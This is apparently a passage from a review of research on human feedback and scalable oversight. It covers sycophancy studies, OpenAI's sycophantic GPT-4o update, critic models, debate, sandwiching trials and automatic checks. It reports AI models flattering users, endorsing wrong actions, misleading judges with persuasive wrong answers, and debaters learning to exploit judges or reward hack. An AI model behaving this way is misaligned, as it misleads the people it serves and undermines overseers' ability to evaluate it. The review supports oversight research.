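Sharma and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that raters reward agreement in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analysed about 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers, using a language model to label how the two answers in each pair differed. Agreement with a person's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer they preferred.

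The crowdworkers had written the prompts themselves, so an answer that agreed with the prompt also agreed with the rater. The analysis can show that agreement correlated with being preferred, but not whether raters overlooked errors in agreeable answers or simply liked being agreed with. The data also predate several generations of models.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Developers can also train on feedback from users. A paid rater typically judges an answer to someone else's question, following written instructions in a set amount of time. Users judge answers to their own questions, so they know better what they wanted, but they also have more to gain from hearing that they are right. Their feedback also covers only those who choose to give it. Chatbot Arena voters fall in between, since they write their own prompts but vote on a site built for comparing models.

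*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how user feedback can go wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

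Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

This is strong evidence that the problem can reach a real product, and Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising user feedback has misled people in practice. But several things changed at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Nor does it show that paid raters would have prevented the problem, because OpenAI did not separate their contribution from the rest of the main reward signal.

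### How much agreement users want

If users always preferred more agreement from models, the amplification result described earlier implies that training on their feedback would keep making models agree more. The findings of two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether users have this preference.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They report that models did so 49% more often than people, which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. On requests for personal advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate, and these differences average 48, so the average model endorsed about 87% of actions. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster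 to be in the wrong, the human rate was 0%, from which no percentage increase can be calculated, and the models' average was 51%. The advice figures count only answers that explicitly took a side, which for a typical model was fewer than a third.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or opposed them. Those with the supportive chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends.

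Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no such demand for extra sycophancy. About 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, a more sycophantic one before others, and no chatbot before the rest. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% favoured what the participant was already inclined to do, compared with 77% for the sycophantic version. Participants found the sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference was not significant at the 5% level.

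The results conflict less than they appear to, because the comparisons were different. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that the opposing chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People liked approval better than condemnation, but the study didn't test how they would rate a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often read neutral answers as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary agreeableness with greater agreeableness. They also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model raised more points for the user's inclination than against it. Their participants may already have had about as much agreement as they wanted. The topics differed too, since a quarrel with a friend affects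 people's view of themselves more than a savings decision does.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% then chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People may therefore want agreement in personal conversation but not when making practical decisions.

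*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviour by comparing an ordinary version of one model with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Participants either discussed policy questions with one of these versions or used it for feedback on their emails. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated neither sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version in each study, the comparison could have missed a modest preference for extra sycophancy.

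None of these experiments trained a model on participants' ratings, so they show what such feedback would reward, not what training would produce. In Naveed and Fain's study, training on participants' satisfaction ratings would favour the ordinary version over the objective one, but the ordinary version was less accurate in a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer (59.6% against 81.9%).

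## Whether raters judge better with help

A person who cannot solve a problem can sometimes still check a solution, given the right evidence. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a small example. A model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. The critique is that the second digit should be 4, which a reader can confirm from one column (5 plus 9 is 14) without redoing the sum.

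Scalable oversight is meant to do the same for answers that raters can't judge unaided, by changing the task so that the decisive evidence is easy to check. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, which describes the problem of supervising a system on goals that take too many resources to evaluate often. By Xing's criterion, such a method helps insofar as it raises the attention multiplier where it matters.

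### Critics that point out flaws

The simplest kind of help is a critique. A model reads a question and an answer and lists what may be wrong, and the rater checks each item. To test whether critiques help, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries of some aspect of a text, including misleading ones with a flaw that was deliberately hard to spot. Other people then listed every fault they could find, with no time limit, either alone or with eight critiques from a model.

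Unaided raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Raters with critiques found it 45% of the time, so they still missed more than half of the flaws. Raters took about as long either way. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided raters' criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted raters', so the assisted raters weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

The results were weaker for comparisons, which RLHF mostly uses. Critiques written by people made raters more accurate at choosing the better of two answers, but the gains from the model's critiques were too small to distinguish from chance. The test may have understated the benefit because its answer key was the combined verdict of five unaided raters. A rater who caught an error that most of those five had missed would be marked wrong.

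In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. They used RLHF, so the critic itself learned from raters, who might reward a convincing complaint about a bug that doesn't exist. To make the rating easier, contractors first inserted a subtle bug into code from ChatGPT and described it. When they then rated critiques of that code, they knew at least one problem that a good critique should mention.

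The resulting critic, CriticGPT, caught more inserted bugs than contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors working with the critic wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews were no more complete than the critic's. Their reviews were more accurate than the critic's, because they deleted some of the nonexistent bugs the critic had reported.

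CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters without critiques marked down 6% of answers first rated flawless. Part of the difference arises because CriticGPT selected which answers got a second look, although this selection is useful to a developer.

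McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better chatbot, but they did not train one on the improved ratings. They warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones. If every rater uses the same critic, its mistakes will not average out.

### Two models on opposite sides

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models defend different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a judge decides which is right. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the judge only needs to follow the dispute to the point that decides it, without solving the problem.

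An influential paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), had language models debate questions about science fiction stories that the models could read and the judges could not. The debates ran for three rounds, and software marked every quotation that matched the story, so judges knew which were real. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge questions it. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate.

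The setup suited debate well. The judges lacked only the text, and a verified quotation supplies the relevant piece of it with almost no effort. Quotations would help less if the judges lacked expertise. A later study by Kenton and others (2024), cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used AI judges. It found that when the debaters had no private information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

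### Testing help with sandwiching

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to test any kind of help. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the model to do the task as well as they can, without expert advice, and experts score the result at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in if models surpass experts, except that experts can still tell whether they succeeded.

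Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. They used existing answer keys instead of experts, and the only help participants had was a chat with the model. Participants answered specialised exam questions, and questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. With help, they beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The sample was tiny, with 100 questions and four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well unaided.

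Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data in *Confirmation bias* and offered a less encouraging explanation. Participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. They may have given their own answer when they knew the subject and accepted the model's answer otherwise. A person and a model can do better together this way than either does alone, without anyone noticing an error, but the advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. However, harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the lower accuracy in those conversations doesn't show that this explanation is right.

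### Trials since 2025

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own trial on questions that few participants could answer from memory, about medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The 192 participants knew that the model, an older one from OpenAI, was usually but not always right. Half of the participants also read its arguments for both possible answers before the conversation.

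In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with 68 judges split evenly between people with mainstream views of the disease and sceptics. Carro and colleagues used scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, with 507 participants across five conditions. By design, about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, were more capable than the judges but had no information that the judges were denied.

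Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while the majority vote of human raters was correct on 80.6%. But the human majority did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. The researchers therefore left the other sentences to the AI and tried nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence ones.

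| Trial | Help | Judges alone | Judges with help | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with a model | 55% | 71% | 75%, the model alone |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0%, after a single adviser |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8%, after a single adviser |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quoted evidence | 69.3% | 73.3% | 60.5%, the AI alone on the same sentences |

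Judges improved in all four trials, but most gains were modest. In Recchia and colleagues' trial, participants would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave. Reading arguments for both sides had no significant overall benefit. In a second study, participants who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Carro and colleagues' judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. The judges who saw a debate had also started about 10 points below those who heard from a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. Combining the votes of small groups of judges after a debate raised accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% if more confident judges counted for more. Letting the judges discuss the debate had no added benefit.

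Of the nine kinds of help in Jain and colleagues' trial, only showing raters the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. Majority votes from people with this help, combined with the AI's ratings of the other sentences, were right 91.3% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. In a later round, the raters had become much better at the task unaided, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

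### When the assistant is persuasive and wrong

An assistant capable enough to help raters may also be able to mislead them. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, about half of the judges who began with the right answer abandoned it after a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict together helped them when the AI was right, but made them do worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. When Khan and colleagues selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, AI judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

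Rahman and colleagues' figures also give a rough idea of how good an adviser has to be. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and in 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. If an adviser is right a share $p$ of the time and judges respond in the same way, their expected accuracy is about

$$0.37 + 0.47p$$

At $p = 0.7$ the formula gives 70%, which equals both the adviser's accuracy and the judges' accuracy after a debate. With a better adviser, judges do better than with debate but worse than if they accepted everything the adviser said. At $p = 0.75$ the formula gives 72%, close to the 71% in Recchia and colleagues' trial, although the tasks were so different that the match is partly luck.

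Consultancy is therefore a harsh baseline, because most real assistants are right more than half the time. But high average accuracy does little to help a developer who needs raters to catch the assistant's mistakes. When the assistant is wrong, the judges in this example are right only 37% of the time.

Defenders of debate reply that a misleading assistant should face an opponent. In a tournament with an AI judge, Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both sides made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, though the analysis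 was exploratory.

Another approach is to withhold the assistant's opinion. Jain and colleagues' raters, shown only search results and quotations, were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, up from 71.3% unaided. When the verdict was incorrect, they were right 64.0% of the time, no worse than their 61.5% unaided. Quotations let raters check a claim themselves, when they might otherwise just trust the assistant's verdict.

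Opposing arguments can also fail to help raters by cancelling each other out. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, including a one-round debate, which neither helped nor harmed raters. They suggest that raters may have ignored the debate.

A more serious gap is that these trials did not train the debaters on human judges' verdicts. Khan and colleagues sampled 16 arguments at a time and had another model choose the most persuasive. Training would push debaters much harder to be persuasive, and might teach them to win for reasons other than being right. Early evidence from AI judges is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training improved accuracy on mathematics but debaters learned to exploit the judge. They cite another in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback.

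Help may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Easier answers and automatic checks

Developers can also make answers easier to check instead of helping raters. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a program. A user is more likely than not to accept a change if its benefit exceeds a penalty for the effort of checking it. If the penalty grows with the square of the change's size, a change three times as large needs nine times the benefit. The assistant may therefore do better to suggest a modest patch than an excellent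 rewrite that takes too much effort to check. It outperformed simpler assistants when checking was the main obstacle, but this result comes only from simulated users.

A more radical approach is AI feedback, in which a model replaces raters in comparing answers. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 version, the model follows principles written by people and also uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. Leike, Wu and colleagues described a similar long-run aim when OpenAI presented Saunders and colleagues' work. They wanted assistants to do all the mental work of evaluation, with people only communicating their preferences.

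An AI judge can read every answer in full, but it may inherit raters' weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that the order and length of arguments swayed AI judges, so they had to run each debate in both orders and limit its length. AI judges also don't reliably benefit from the help that benefits people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. People still have to write the principles, and Jain and colleagues expect that people will need to keep contributing as human values change.

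No judge is needed where a program can check the answer. A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected result. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect the result, but the test checks only what its writer thought to include, which was the weakness of the easy tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that many of the tests it had audited in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, did this, even though software developers had screened the set in 2024 partly to remove unfair tests.

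Proof checkers such as Lean are much stricter, because they verify that every step of a mathematical argument follows from earlier ones. A rater no longer has to follow the proof, but someone must make sure that it proves the right thing. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The formal statement might say that, for any given number, there are two larger primes that differ by at most 2. If it doesn't also require the primes to be different, a prime can be paired with itself, and the checker will accept a proof that shows only that there are infinitely many primes. Reading the statement is far less work than reading the proof, but the reader must still know the subject and pay attention to notice the missing condition.
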